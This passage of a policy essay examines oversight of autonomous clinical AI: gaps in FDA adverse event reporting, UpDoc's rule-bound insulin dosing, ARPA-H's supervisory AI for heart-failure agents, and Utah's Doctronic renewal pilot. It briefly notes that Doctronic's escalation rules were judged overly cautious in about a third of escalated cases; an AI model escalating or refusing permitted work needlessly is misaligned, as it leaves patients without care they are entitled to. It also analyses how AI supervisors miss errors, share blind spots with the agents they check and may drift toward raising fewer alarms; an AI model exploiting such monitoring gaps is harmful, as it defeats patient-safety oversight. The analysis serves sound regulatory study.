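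If the patient's cardiologist does suspect the agent but works in a private practice, she has no duty to report it. She might call the company, which then has 30 days to decide whether it must tell the FDA. Its engineers find that the rule worked as written and that the clinic hadn't ordered a recent blood test. The company must still report the patient's serious injury if the agent may have contributed to it, whether the fault lies in the design or with the clinic. But if the nurse had caught the problem in time, the company would have to report it only if the agent had malfunctioned, and it could argue that software that followed its specification hadn't malfunctioned.

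If a report does reach the FDA, someone still has to connect it with similar ones. The company would probably use the code "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings". In the FDA's counts for June to October 2026, reporters had used that code more than 250,000 times, for all kinds of devices. None of the most common codes mentions AI or a failed self-check. To find out how often self-checks had passed wrong outputs, an analyst would have to search the free text, and would find only the cases where the reporter had mentioned the check.

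A rough calculation with invented proportions shows how few reports might reach the FDA. In the earlier example, a check that caught 40 percent of errors let through 120 wrong outputs out of 10,000. Suppose one in ten of those causes serious harm, doctors link a quarter of the harms to the software, and a third of those cases lead to a report. The FDA would then receive one report. With the much better check, which let through only 20 wrong outputs, it would most likely receive none. A regulator can't tell a good self-check from a poor one by the difference between one report and zero. The result would be similar for any tool whose errors are hard to recognize.

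Some errors can't appear in a report about one patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that estimates an 80 percent chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 turn out to be ill. The estimates are clearly too high, but no single one is provably wrong, because a patient with an 80 percent chance of disease may still be healthy. Someone can find the fault only by comparing many estimates with the patients' outcomes, and Part 803 doesn't require anyone to do that.

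### Better forms

The simplest reform is to add fields for AI to adverse event reports. In a December 2025 letter, the American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations, told the FDA that categories for death, injury and malfunction don't capture the risks specific to AI (AHA (2025)). It suggested fields for unstable results and for differences between the patients a tool was trained on and those it is now used on. For a tool with a self-check, the most useful fields would be the software version, the self-check's result, and whether a clinician saw the output before it took effect.

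Reporters already leave many fields blank, and they may not know the answers to the new ones. A family doctor can't say how the patients in the training data differed from her own, though the manufacturer could. New fields also wouldn't capture the many errors that nobody reports. But they would make existing reports easier to find and compare, and they would cost little. Reporters chose the code for "appropriate term not available" more than 13,000 times in the same 2026 counts, so the current list is too narrow for other devices as well.

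### Regular reports on self-checks and overrides

Manufacturers could also report on their tools at fixed intervals instead of waiting for someone to be harmed. Babic and colleagues propose quarterly updates on changes in the training data, the patients and the places where a device is used, with checks on whether it treats similar patients alike. A manufacturer could also report how many outputs the tool produced, how many the self-check held back, how often clinicians overrode the check, and how many released outputs later proved wrong. Unlike MAUDE, such a report would include the number of uses.

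Records of clinicians' overrides would help regulators detect false alarms, which the tool's own log doesn't identify. In the earlier example, a good check and a poor one each held back 180 outputs. Clinicians reviewing the poor check's holds would find that 100 of the outputs were correct and release them, which would produce a high override rate. That rate wouldn't reveal the 120 errors that the poor check had let through. Overrides can also be wrong, since a tired clinician may dismiss a valid warning.

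A company might also be tempted to weaken its check to improve these numbers. If the check held back fewer outputs, clinicians would have fewer occasions to override it, and the company's quarterly report would look better. A regulator would therefore need to measure separately how many released outputs were wrong.

### A shared registry

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), published by the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes a registry in which hospitals that use the same AI device pool their results. Pooling could show that a problem that looks like bad luck at one hospital is common across 20. Software would search patients' records for wrong outputs and safety problems, including those that harmed nobody, and send only anonymous summaries to the registry. The registry would alert the FDA and the manufacturer to worrying patterns.

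Coleman and Pencina would limit this monitoring to devices with unpredictable outputs and a medium or high risk of harm. Devices that adapt to new data would instead repeat tests at growing intervals, and manufacturers could reuse the test data from their original submission. Reusing the data saves the cost of labeling new cases and would show whether an adaptive device had changed. But a fixed test set can't reveal poor results on a new kind of patient. The proposal allows hospitals to supply more test data, and for an autonomous tool this should probably be required.

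Participation would be voluntary, but Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join to avoid lawsuits. Courts sometimes protect a device maker because a doctor understood the risks and chose the device for the patient. Coleman and Pencina doubt that this defence would work for complex AI, whose risks a doctor can't fully judge. It would presumably be weaker still for a tool that acts without a doctor. But fear of lawsuits could discourage a company from looking for errors. Coleman and Pencina also suggest that a supplier of record systems could run the registry. If Epic ran it, the company would be monitoring some of its own products, because it sells predictive tools as well as record systems.

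The case for sharing the work is that the FDA can't do it alone. Under section 522 of the device statute, the agency can order a manufacturer to study a device after sale, but it has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to do this much more often. In November 2026, ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, said it would work with the FDA to track AI devices in hospitals. ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop a method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), and advises buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

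### Auditing the outputs that passed

Unlike the random audit of released outputs described earlier, all these reforms still depend on someone noticing an error or on software finding traces of it in a record.

Clinics could make these audits practical by pooling their results. If 20 clinics each audited 50 released outputs a year, at ten minutes per case, each would need a little over eight hours. Together they would review 1,000 cases and find about two mistakes if the tool had the good check from the earlier example, or about twelve if it had the poor one. If six or more mistakes triggered an investigation, the poor check would trigger one 98 percent of the time and the good check about 2 percent. The FDA would learn more from those 1,000 cases than from waiting for the one report in the earlier calculation.

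Even with the poor check, a single clinic's 50 cases would contain less than one mistake on average, so the audit could easily miss a problem confined to that clinic. Ten minutes may also be too short. To judge whether a patient's potassium was really normal, the reviewer may need a later blood test that nobody ordered.

Hospitals also worry about who will do the work. The AHA supports monitoring but says vendors must be responsible for the tools they sell, because a hospital often can't see why a model went wrong. It also says that many rural hospitals lack the staff to do this monitoring and have not adopted AI tools for that reason. If every user had to run its own audit, these hospitals might go without a tool that would help their patients. It would be fairer for the manufacturer to pay, since it earns money from every clinic that uses the tool. But someone outside the company should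 draw the sample and judge the cases, or the manufacturer would again be checking its own work.

### Are the existing rules enough?

The device industry opposes new monitoring rules specific to AI. In comments to the FDA, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that manufacturers already have to gather feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products under the agency's quality rules (RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that companies already study device logs and complaints. A second set of rules could duplicate paperwork, and the existing rules are broad enough to let a careful manufacturer audit its released outputs.

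But complaints and logs are poor sources for this kind of error. A patient who doesn't know the agent made a mistake can't complain about it, and the log records that the check passed. The existing system also has trouble with the complaints it does receive. RAPS reports that complaint handling and feedback is among the most common problems FDA inspectors have recorded under the quality rules that took effect in 2026.

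The FDA could address much of the industry's objection by keeping the existing system and specifying what that system must include for autonomous tools. For a new type of device, the agency could require a yearly audit of released outputs as a special control. Manufacturers would run the audit through their existing quality systems, and those whose tools only advise clinicians could do less.

The defibrillator order partly supports the industry's view, because the FDA acted on ordinary reports and recalls without a special reporting system. But a device that fails to deliver a shock is hard to overlook, so the agency had about 72,000 reports, and it still took years to act. Relying on the same process for AI software would be risky, especially if the FDA starts accepting monitoring after sale in place of some evidence before sale.

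## UpDoc and the ADVOCATE program: fixed rules and supervisory AI as checks on an agent

Adverse event reports reveal few software mistakes, so an agent that changes patients' drugs needs a check that works before anyone takes a wrong dose. In UpDoc, an insulin program the FDA cleared in December 2025, a language model talks to the patient, but rules set by the patient's clinician determine the dose. In ADVOCATE, the federal program that funds Atman's heart-failure agent, a second AI will monitor the agent and stop it if necessary. Fixed rules are easy to test, but they depend on what the language model records. A supervisory AI could catch a wider range of mistakes, but someone has to measure how many it misses.

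### How UpDoc adjusts insulin

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin at home. The clinician prescribes it and enters a plan in a web portal. The plan specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-sugar target, the rule for changing the dose, and what happens if the patient reports low blood sugar or certain symptoms. The patient uses a keypad, chat or voice to report readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, and the software calculates the next dose. The clinician can look up the history but doesn't review each dose first, so UpDoc is an autonomous tool by the definition used earlier.

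Suppose a patient takes 20 units a night, her target range is 80 to 130 mg/dL, and her morning readings average 170. Her plan adds two units every three days while the average is too high, so UpDoc tells her to take 22. By default, no adjustment may exceed 20 percent (four units in her case), though her clinician can change that limit.

The FDA's public documents describe a "Conversation Service" but never mention a language model, which may be why the Congressional Research Service found no generative AI among authorized devices. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that UpDoc described the product in June 2026 as the first device software to use patient-facing language models. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* cites a patent in which the model conducts the conversation and fills in data fields, and a clinical algorithm uses those fields to set the dose.

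### Clearance without a clinical trial

UpDoc went through 510(k) in less than three months. Its predicate was d-Nav, Hygieia's insulin calculator. d-Nav's patients enter their data by keypad and, like UpDoc's, receive their next dose without a clinician reviewing it. Because UpDoc didn't remove a human reviewer, equivalence was easier to argue than it would be for an agent that takes over a cardiologist's decisions.

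The company's 510(k) summary, published with the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), lists software, cybersecurity and usability tests, followed by the sentence "No clinical testing was performed." According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the usability studies showed that patients and clinicians could carry out the critical tasks safely. Neither document reports how often the software correctly recorded what patients said.

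There is a reasonable case for clearing UpDoc on this evidence. Its arithmetic resembles d-Nav's, a clinician sets the limits for each patient, and engineers can test the calculator thoroughly without patients. But the main new feature is the conversation, and the 510(k) summary treats voice and chat as just another way of entering data. Unlike a keypad, a language model has to work out what the patient meant.

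The FDA also authorized a change control plan for UpDoc. According to its public description, every update must keep the dosing rules deterministic, so that the same data always produce the same dose, and must pass all automated tests. Readings imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. Within those limits, the company may raise the highest dose clinicians can set, add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, and change the definitions of symptoms the software recognizes.

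The 510(k) summary says that new definitions must not alter the clinical decision logic. But if UpDoc dropped shakiness from its definition of "hypoglycemia symptoms", a patient who reported shakiness might get a different instruction, even with the same dosing formula. The listed changes don't include replacing the language model, so the public documents don't show what the company would have to test if its supplier withdrew the current one.

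### The earlier insulin trial

Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, tested a similar arrangement at four Stanford primary-care clinics. Clinicians usually adjust insulin at visits three to six months apart, too seldom for many patients. In the trial, the clinician chose a plan in a web portal, and the patient spent about two minutes a day checking in through an Amazon smart speaker. The software followed fixed rules and didn't use a large language model.

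The researchers randomly assigned 32 adults to the software or to ordinary care for eight weeks. The software adjusted each patient's dose 7.3 times on average, compared with 1.6 in ordinary care. Thirteen of the 16 patients using the software reached their blood-sugar goal, as did four of the 16 in ordinary care. Patients using the software had 11 episodes of mild low blood sugar, and those in ordinary care had ten. The software lowered the dose each time one of its patients had an episode.

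No one in either group had a severe episode, but with only 16 patients using the software, the true share who would have one within eight weeks could be as high as 17 percent. Patients reported most of the data themselves, and blood sugar rose in the comparison group, which may have exaggerated the benefit. The trial supports frequent adjustment by fixed rules, but it can't show how well a language model would record patients' answers.

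### What a rule check can and cannot guarantee

If engineers have programmed a maximum dose correctly, UpDoc will never tell a patient to take more, however confused the conversation becomes. They can prove this by testing values on both sides of the limit. No AI judge described so far offers such a guarantee.

The guarantee covers only what the rule states. A 20 percent limit on each adjustment, for example, doesn't limit the total. If wrong readings led to a 20 percent increase every three days, ten increases would take a patient from 20 units of insulin to about 124 within a month. Only the maximum dose would prevent this, so the clinician has to choose it with care.

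A rule also can't act on information the model fails to record. Suppose the patient says, "I've been a bit shaky before lunch, but it's probably the coffee." Shakiness can be a sign of low blood sugar. If the model records the symptom, UpDoc follows the clinician's instructions for it. If the plan doesn't mention that symptom, UpDoc locks as a precaution and tells her to seek medical attention. But if the model attributes the shakiness to coffee and records no symptoms, UpDoc doesn't lock, and the rule raises her insulin when she may need less.

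The rule check has a sensitivity of zero for symptoms the model fails to record, even if it has passed every software test. If patients mention a symptom in 1,000 check-ins and the model records it in 970, the rules receive the same input for the other 30 as they would if those patients had not mentioned it.

Makers can reduce the risk by collecting some data outside the conversation. UpDoc can receive readings directly from a blood-sugar meter, so the model cannot mishear them. Symptoms have to come from the patient, but the software could ask about each important one separately and read the answers back. The maker could also have clinicians label several hundred real conversations in which patients mentioned a symptom, then count how many of those symptoms the model recorded. That would be far cheaper than a trial, and the maker could repeat it for each new language.

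### The heart-failure program

ADVOCATE has a more ambitious aim than UpDoc's insulin product. ARPA-H wants its heart-failure agents to write and change prescriptions, and it wants to end the practice of having clinicians approve an AI's output before treatment. In September 2026, ARPA-H announced six teams for the four-year, $62.7 million program:

| Team | Job | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Atman Health | Heart-failure agent | A language model handles conversation, and fixed rules make clinical decisions |
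| Tempus AI | Heart-failure agent | Extends the company's patient app, Olivia, with closer analysis when a patient's health changes |
| UpDoc | Heart-failure agent | Rules written by clinicians check every action before it takes effect |
| Stanford University | Supervisory agent | An outlier filter, a rule screen and an auditing agent |
| Duke University | Testing in health systems | Five health systems and rural sites, using two brands of record system |
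| Kaiser Permanente | Testing in health systems | 21 medical centers and more than 260 clinics |

UpDoc's rules may have a harder task in the heart-failure agent than in the insulin product, where they calculate the dose. In the heart-failure agent, they compare a proposed action with approved protocols, so they can reject a forbidden action but not necessarily a poor choice among permitted ones. If a protocol allows the agent either to raise a drug's dose or to wait for another blood test, both options will pass, even when waiting is clearly safer for that patient.

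Each agent team must submit its product to the FDA within 24 months of its contract, or by about September 2028. The call for proposals sets out this schedule, though the final contracts may differ:

| Months | Development | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Prototypes of the agents and the supervisor | From month 9, an outside evaluator tests them on synthetic patients |
| 13–24 | Connection to hospital records and submission to the FDA | From month 21, the evaluator compares the agents with cardiologists, using real people |
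| 25–39 | Use in health systems | The health systems randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care |

The outside evaluator is the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. ARPA-H can drop teams after each of its studies.

The agents will also go through smaller trials before submission. According to *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026), UpDoc plans trials under an investigational device exemption, which lets a company test an unauthorized device on patients. Atman aims to apply for the same exemption at month 12. At Kaiser, shadow deployments will come before the randomized trials, which will count hospital stays, emergency visits, deaths from heart disease and serious adverse events.

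Manesh Patel, the cardiologist who leads Duke's technical work, says in Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* that AI is reshaping medicine "with great promise but little proof." The large trials are meant to supply that proof, but they start around the time the companies must file with the FDA. Unless the agency waits for the results, it will have to judge the agents before anyone has seen how the supervisory AI performs in daily care. It could at first authorize an agent only if a clinician approves each prescription, then lift that condition if the trials go well.

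### Why ARPA-H wants software to do the watching

About 7.7 million Americans have heart failure, according to Hodson. If one in ten used an agent and checked in once a day, clinicians would have 770,000 conversations to review daily. At two minutes each, the length of a check-in during the insulin trial, this would take about 3,200 clinicians working eight hours every day. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, so requiring a specialist to read every conversation would keep the agent from many of the patients it is meant for.

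Software can also respond before a prescription goes out. ARPA-H wants the supervisory AI to respond within a second, while a clinician might not review the same conversation until the next morning. Physicians who read everything still miss many errors, as the experiments with AI-drafted messages showed.

In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety". The program's manager, Haider Warraich, a cardiologist, expects the supervisory AI to be harder to build than the agents. Whyte's objection would be much weaker if the supervisory AI caught more errors than a busy physician would, but ARPA-H can establish that only by testing both on the same cases.

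### Stanford's three stages

Stanford's supervisor will check an agent in stages that use progressively more computing power. An outlier filter checks for unusual behavior, such as a dose far from what similar patients receive. A set of fixed rules screens for known dangers. An auditing agent then researches a case in depth and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim, so that a clinician can inspect its reasoning. The supervisor can let an action proceed, send it to a clinician or, if the supervised agent's reasoning deteriorates, put that agent into a safe mode.

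ARPA-H's announcement doesn't specify which cases reach the auditor. Auditing every case would make the supervisor slow and expensive, so the cheaper stages probably select which cases the auditor examines. An error that looks ordinary may therefore never reach the one stage able to recognize it. For example, when an agent raises spironolactone because of a five-month-old potassium result, the filter has nothing unusual to flag, since the dose is common and the recorded potassium is normal. The rule screen may use the same old value. The auditor might notice the date of the test, but only if the case reached it.

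Suppose the filter forwards 80 percent of errors to the rule screen, the rule screen forwards 90 percent of those to the auditor, and the auditor catches 90 percent of what it receives. The supervisor then catches 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65 percent of errors. If every action instead went through all three stages and any stage could block it, the supervisor would catch 99.8 percent, provided each stage's misses were independent of the others'. It would also raise more false alarms. A regulator therefore needs to know the sensitivity of the whole system, because the same figures for each stage can produce either result. Also sending the auditor a random sample of ordinary-looking cases would help show what the first two stages miss.

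### How independent is the supervisor?

Even a well-designed supervisor will approve the agent's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. The supervisor's independence depends on who developed it, which model family it uses, what data it was trained on, what its developer stands to gain, and whether it can stop the agent.

ADVOCATE handles the choice of developer well. Stanford builds the supervisor, and three companies build the agents. One organization could have applied to build both, but ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* required it to submit "separate, technically independent proposals." The health systems that run the final trials cannot build either product, but their clinicians may advise the developers as independent consultants if they disclose any conflict of interest.

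The choice of models is less clear. The call for proposals ruled out new foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build products on, for both the agents and the supervisor. All the teams must therefore start from existing models, and only a few companies make the most capable ones. UpDoc is working with OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA, while ARPA-H didn't name the model behind Stanford's auditor in its announcement. In ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Teaming Profiles*, a page where applicants looked for partners, one model developer offered its technology for both agents and supervisors. The experiments on AI judges suggest that two models from the same family may share blind spots.

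Building the auditor on a different model family from the agent's would only be a temporary fix. ARPA-H wants the auditor to work with any clinical agent, so it would eventually oversee one built on the same model as itself. Stanford could prepare by keeping two versions of the auditor, built on different model families, and assigning each agent the version that shares fewer errors with it.

Shared data are the main threat to the supervisor's independence from the agent. ARPA-H calls separate training "essential" to keep the supervisor from simply agreeing with the agent, but the same health systems will supply patient records to both sides, and clinicians will give feedback to both. If a hospital's records often omit drugs that patients buy without a prescription, neither AI will learn to ask about them. Stanford could reserve one health system's records for its own use, or have clinicians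 who never work with the agents label its test cases.

Stanford's incentives are mixed. It doesn't earn money from each prescription the agent writes, so it has less reason than a manufacturer to let doubtful actions through. But it needs a working agent to supervise, and its supervisor will be of little use if hospitals switch it off for blocking too many actions. ARPA-H chose three agent teams and can drop a poor one, but it has only one supervisor team, so it would find a bad result from the supervisor much harder to act on. Everyone who wrote the paper on the 2023 insulin trial worked at Stanford, so the university should disclose any financial ties between its researchers and UpDoc.

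Under the call for proposals, the supervisor would have a connection through which it could change an agent's settings and control it directly while it is working. This would give it considerable power to stop the agent. However, the health systems will decide how to use that control, and each should decide in advance what happens if the supervisor goes offline. An agent that keeps working would lack its main safeguard, but stopping it would mean handing its patients to clinicians, and a rural clinic may not have enough clinicians to take them.

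### Who checks the supervisor?

Johns Hopkins will run an evaluation during the program, independently of the developers. But its findings will depend on what it measures, and ARPA-H's targets for the supervisory AI don't include sensitivity, the share of the agent's errors that the supervisor catches. One target for the second year is an "ability to ascertain accuracy of clinical agent" above 95 percent. If that means the share of correct verdicts, a supervisor that approved everything could meet the target as long as the agent was right more than 95 percent of the time.

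ARPA-H also wants the agents' serious error rate below 3 percent by then. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and makes 300 serious errors, right at that limit:

| Supervisor | Errors caught | False alarms | Correct verdicts | Sensitivity | Passed-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 97.0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Catches nine in ten errors | 270 | 420 | 95.5% | 90% | 0.3% |

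Both supervisors score above 95 percent, and the one that approves everything scores higher. But if an agent made a serious error in 3 percent of dose changes, and the errors were independent, a patient who had ten dose changes would have a 26 percent chance of at least one serious error under that supervisor, and about a 3 percent chance under the other.

The program has ample resources to measure the supervisor's sensitivity. To show with 95 percent confidence that the supervisor catches at least 95 percent of serious errors, the program would need it to catch all of 59 real errors, or all but two of 124. An agent with a 3 percent error rate would produce 59 errors in about 2,000 actions. Clinicians would have to judge every one of those actions without seeing the supervisor's verdict, which would take about 330 hours at ten minutes each. Testing would take longer with a more accurate agent.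 At an error rate of 0.3 percent, clinicians would need to judge about 20,000 actions.

The errors should come from the agents' own work, since planted ones are often easier to catch. Johns Hopkins will also test the systems' limits with unusual cases. These tests can help find weaknesses, but they don't measure sensitivity. Simulated patients may also describe their symptoms more plainly than the woman who blamed her coffee.

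Kaiser's shadow deployments would be a good place for this measurement, because clinicians could judge the agent's proposals for real patients before any of them took effect. Duke's sites could then show whether the supervisor works as well with a different record system or in a rural clinic. The randomized trials can't replace this measurement, because they test the agent and supervisor together.

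A single measurement won't stay valid for long, because ARPA-H wants the supervisor to keep learning from clinicians' feedback. If clinicians comment mainly on the cases it flags, it will learn which alarms were false but not which errors it missed. This could gradually teach it to raise fewer alarms, including correct ones. Regularly reviewing a random sample of approved actions would guard against this, and someone other than Stanford would have to take over the review when the program ends.

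ARPA-H hopes the FDA will qualify the supervisor as a medical device development tool, a status for methods that device makers may use to produce evidence about their products. The FDA brings up supervisory agents in its 2026 discussion paper. Sharing one qualified supervisor would save companies from each building their own, and Warraich would like it to be open source, which would let outsiders look for its faults. But a blind spot in a shared supervisor would affect every agent that relied on it. Its sensitivity on heart-failure drugs would also be weak evidence of how well it could check an agent that adjusts epilepsy drugs, so each new use would need its own test.

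## Doctronic in Utah: prescription renewals without a doctor

The heart-failure agents are still in development, but an AI has been renewing prescriptions for patients in Utah since January 2026. The state waived some licensing rules so that its maker, the online health assistant company Doctronic, could test automatic renewal of about 190 medicines. At first, Doctronic's physicians approve every renewal. Their role then shrinks in stages until the system's own rules determine when a patient needs a doctor. Doctronic reports that physicians agreed with 97 percent of the AI's renewals, but it counts a renewal as agreed if at least one of two company physicians accepted it.

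### How the state set its rules aside

Utah used a regulatory sandbox, a program that lets a company test a product under relaxed rules for a limited time while the state collects data. The legislature created the sandbox in 2024 and put a new Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in charge of it. The office can waive a rule only if the agency that regulates the field also signs. Earlier participants included a mental health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions (JD Supra, *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*). Texas, Arizona and Delaware also have sandboxes, and a bill in the US Senate would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years (Hooper Lundy).

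Utah officials and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, although the published copy is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). For 12 months, the state's licensing division would not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. The agreement also excused Doctronic from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

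Under another waiver, the division won't discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI handled, as long as they had no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes "an accountable practitioner behind every order", but this waiver removes part of that accountability, although patients keep their right to sue.

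### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

A renewal takes five steps under the agreement:

1. The patient proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the name, drug and dose from the photograph and looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician.
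3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It also asks whether she has had the appropriate laboratory tests.
4. The system applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case, meaning that it passes the case to a physician.
5. The pharmacy receives the renewal with a notice that an AI produced it. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

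The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient pays $4 and can ask for a physician at any point. If the AI doesn't clear her request, she can have a free video visit, according to Medical Economics (2026).

Doctronic's self-checks include a fixed list of permitted drugs, rules for escalating complex or conflicting cases, and an AI judge that reviews every conversation. The agreement sets no minimum sensitivity for any of them.

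### Three phases of physician review

Under the signed agreement, physicians would review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review the decisions after the prescriptions reached the pharmacy. From then on, they would review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month and analyze escalated cases every quarter.

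The state later changed the first threshold so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. There are nine groups, according to Deseret News (2026). This is an improvement because 250 uneventful allergy prescriptions can no longer qualify the system to renew blood thinners. But the new threshold counts prescriptions instead of patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). If the AI fails to learn that one of them is pregnant, the same mistake may affect all her renewals, so 250 prescriptions from 120 people provide less evidence than 250 from 250 people.

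The agreement lists measures for deciding whether to advance, including how often the system agrees with physicians, but sets no passing scores. The amount of review in the second phase is also uncertain. The agreement requires physicians to check all of the next 1,000 cases, while Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would sample 10 percent.

After seven months, the whole pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician approved each renewal before it went out. Doctronic's system was therefore not yet autonomous by the definition used earlier.

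### What happened to 2,317 requests

On October 22, 2026, the public radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them (Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026)). Even if all of those counted, at most two of the nine groups could have reached the threshold of 250.

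Escalation to physicians probably explains only a small part of the gap. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated 28 percent. If that split held through September, 600 completed renewals would imply about 230 escalations. That would leave nearly 1,500 requests unexplained. Some patients may have asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, failed the identity check or given up halfway. The published figures don't separate these groups, although Doctronic must give the state monthly counts of accepted and denied requests.

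The effect of these unfinished requests depends on what the patients did next, as it does for the eye patients who got no result. A patient who went back to her own doctor lost a few minutes, but one who stopped taking her blood-pressure drug was the kind of patient the pilot was meant to help.

### What 97 percent agreement counts

In the first five months, the first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91 percent of the time. In the other cases, that physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed them. Doctronic's 97 percent figure is the share of renewals that at least one of the two physicians considered appropriate.

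This rule makes it easy for a bad renewal to count as agreement. If each physician independently recognizes 70 percent of bad renewals, a single physician would approve 30 percent of them, but at least one of two would approve 51 percent. A better safety measure would be to count every renewal that either physician questioned, and then find out who was right.

The state has a reasonable defence of the lower figure. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, state officials reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. If so, nobody should expect an agreement rate near 100 percent. But two physicians can also agree because both lack the same fact. They judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so if the patient never mentioned a recent hospital stay, neither physician would have known about it. The state's agreement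 with Doctronic also doesn't require reviewers to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, so automation bias may have raised the rate.

Utah's Department of Commerce had earlier cited an even higher figure, saying the AI's prescription recommendations matched those of physicians in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). This figure probably comes from a study of 500 urgent-care visits that Doctronic cited in its proposal and that both of its founders co-wrote. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of those visits, and its top diagnosis matched in 81 percent. The study was not an external validation of renewals, because treating a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug.

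Outside review of the company's results began late. Nonalgorithmic reports that the state now has ten volunteer clinicians doing it. It also reports 13 renewals that raised safety concerns and on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If these were among the fewer than 600 completed renewals, the rate was above 2 percent. A safety concern doesn't necessarily mean a patient was harmed, and Doctronic reports no adverse events. About three months into the pilot, the state reported that Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements as posing between no risk and "minor-to-moderate risk" (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

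### What no serious errors in 250 cases would show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals in one group of medicines and find no serious error. As in the calculation for Pieces' summaries, the upper 95 percent limit is the error rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance, if the cases are independent:

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percent

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of the upper limit. The last column below shows how many serious errors could occur in the next 100,000 renewals at that rate.

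| Cases reviewed, no serious error found | Upper 95% limit | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (first phase) | 1.2% | about 1,200 |
| 350 (adding a 10% sample of the next 1,000) | 0.85% | about 850 |
| 1,250 (adding all of the next 1,000) | 0.24% | about 240 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits. But a regulator who allows autonomous renewal after 250 clean cases has not ruled out a serious error in about one of every 84 renewals. A system that made a serious error in one of every 200 renewals would still have a 29 percent chance of passing with no errors. Regulators would therefore learn much more from reviewing all of the next 1,000 cases than from sampling a tenth of them, although those patients will already have received their prescriptions.

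The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every serious error. If they recognize only half, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true rate of 2.4 percent. And the result applies only to the version they reviewed. Doctronic plans to keep improving its system, but the agreement doesn't require a new round of full review after an update.

### The errors that nobody escalates

At the rates from the first five months, the system would escalate 280 of every 1,000 cases it decided. Physicians judged 69 percent of escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious, so 193 of the 280 would be appropriate and 87 overly cautious. The system would recommend renewing the other 720. The first physician would question about 65 of those renewals, and both physicians would question about 22.

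If a case counts as an error only when both physicians object, the escalation rules caught 193 of the 215 cases that needed a doctor, a sensitivity of 90 percent. If one objection is enough, they caught 193 of 258, or 75 percent. Calculating either figure requires reviewing the renewals the system recommended. Reviewers who looked only at the 280 escalated cases would see all 87 false alarms and none of the missed errors, and might conclude that the system was too careful.

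That conclusion could lead to a less safe system. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overly cautious decisions. This may be sensible, since needless escalations waste patients' time. But a looser rule may approve some cases that should be escalated, so the company would need to measure missed errors again after the change.

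Some errors go undetected even when physicians review every renewal. Suppose a hospital tells a patient with heart failure to stop sacubitril-valsartan, a drug on Doctronic's list, because her potassium is too high. The old prescription is still active in Surescripts. She assumes the hospital meant only a short break and doesn't mention the instruction. The system finds no conflicting information, so it doesn't escalate the case, and a physician reading the same conversation approves the renewal. In a JAMA Internal Medicine article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

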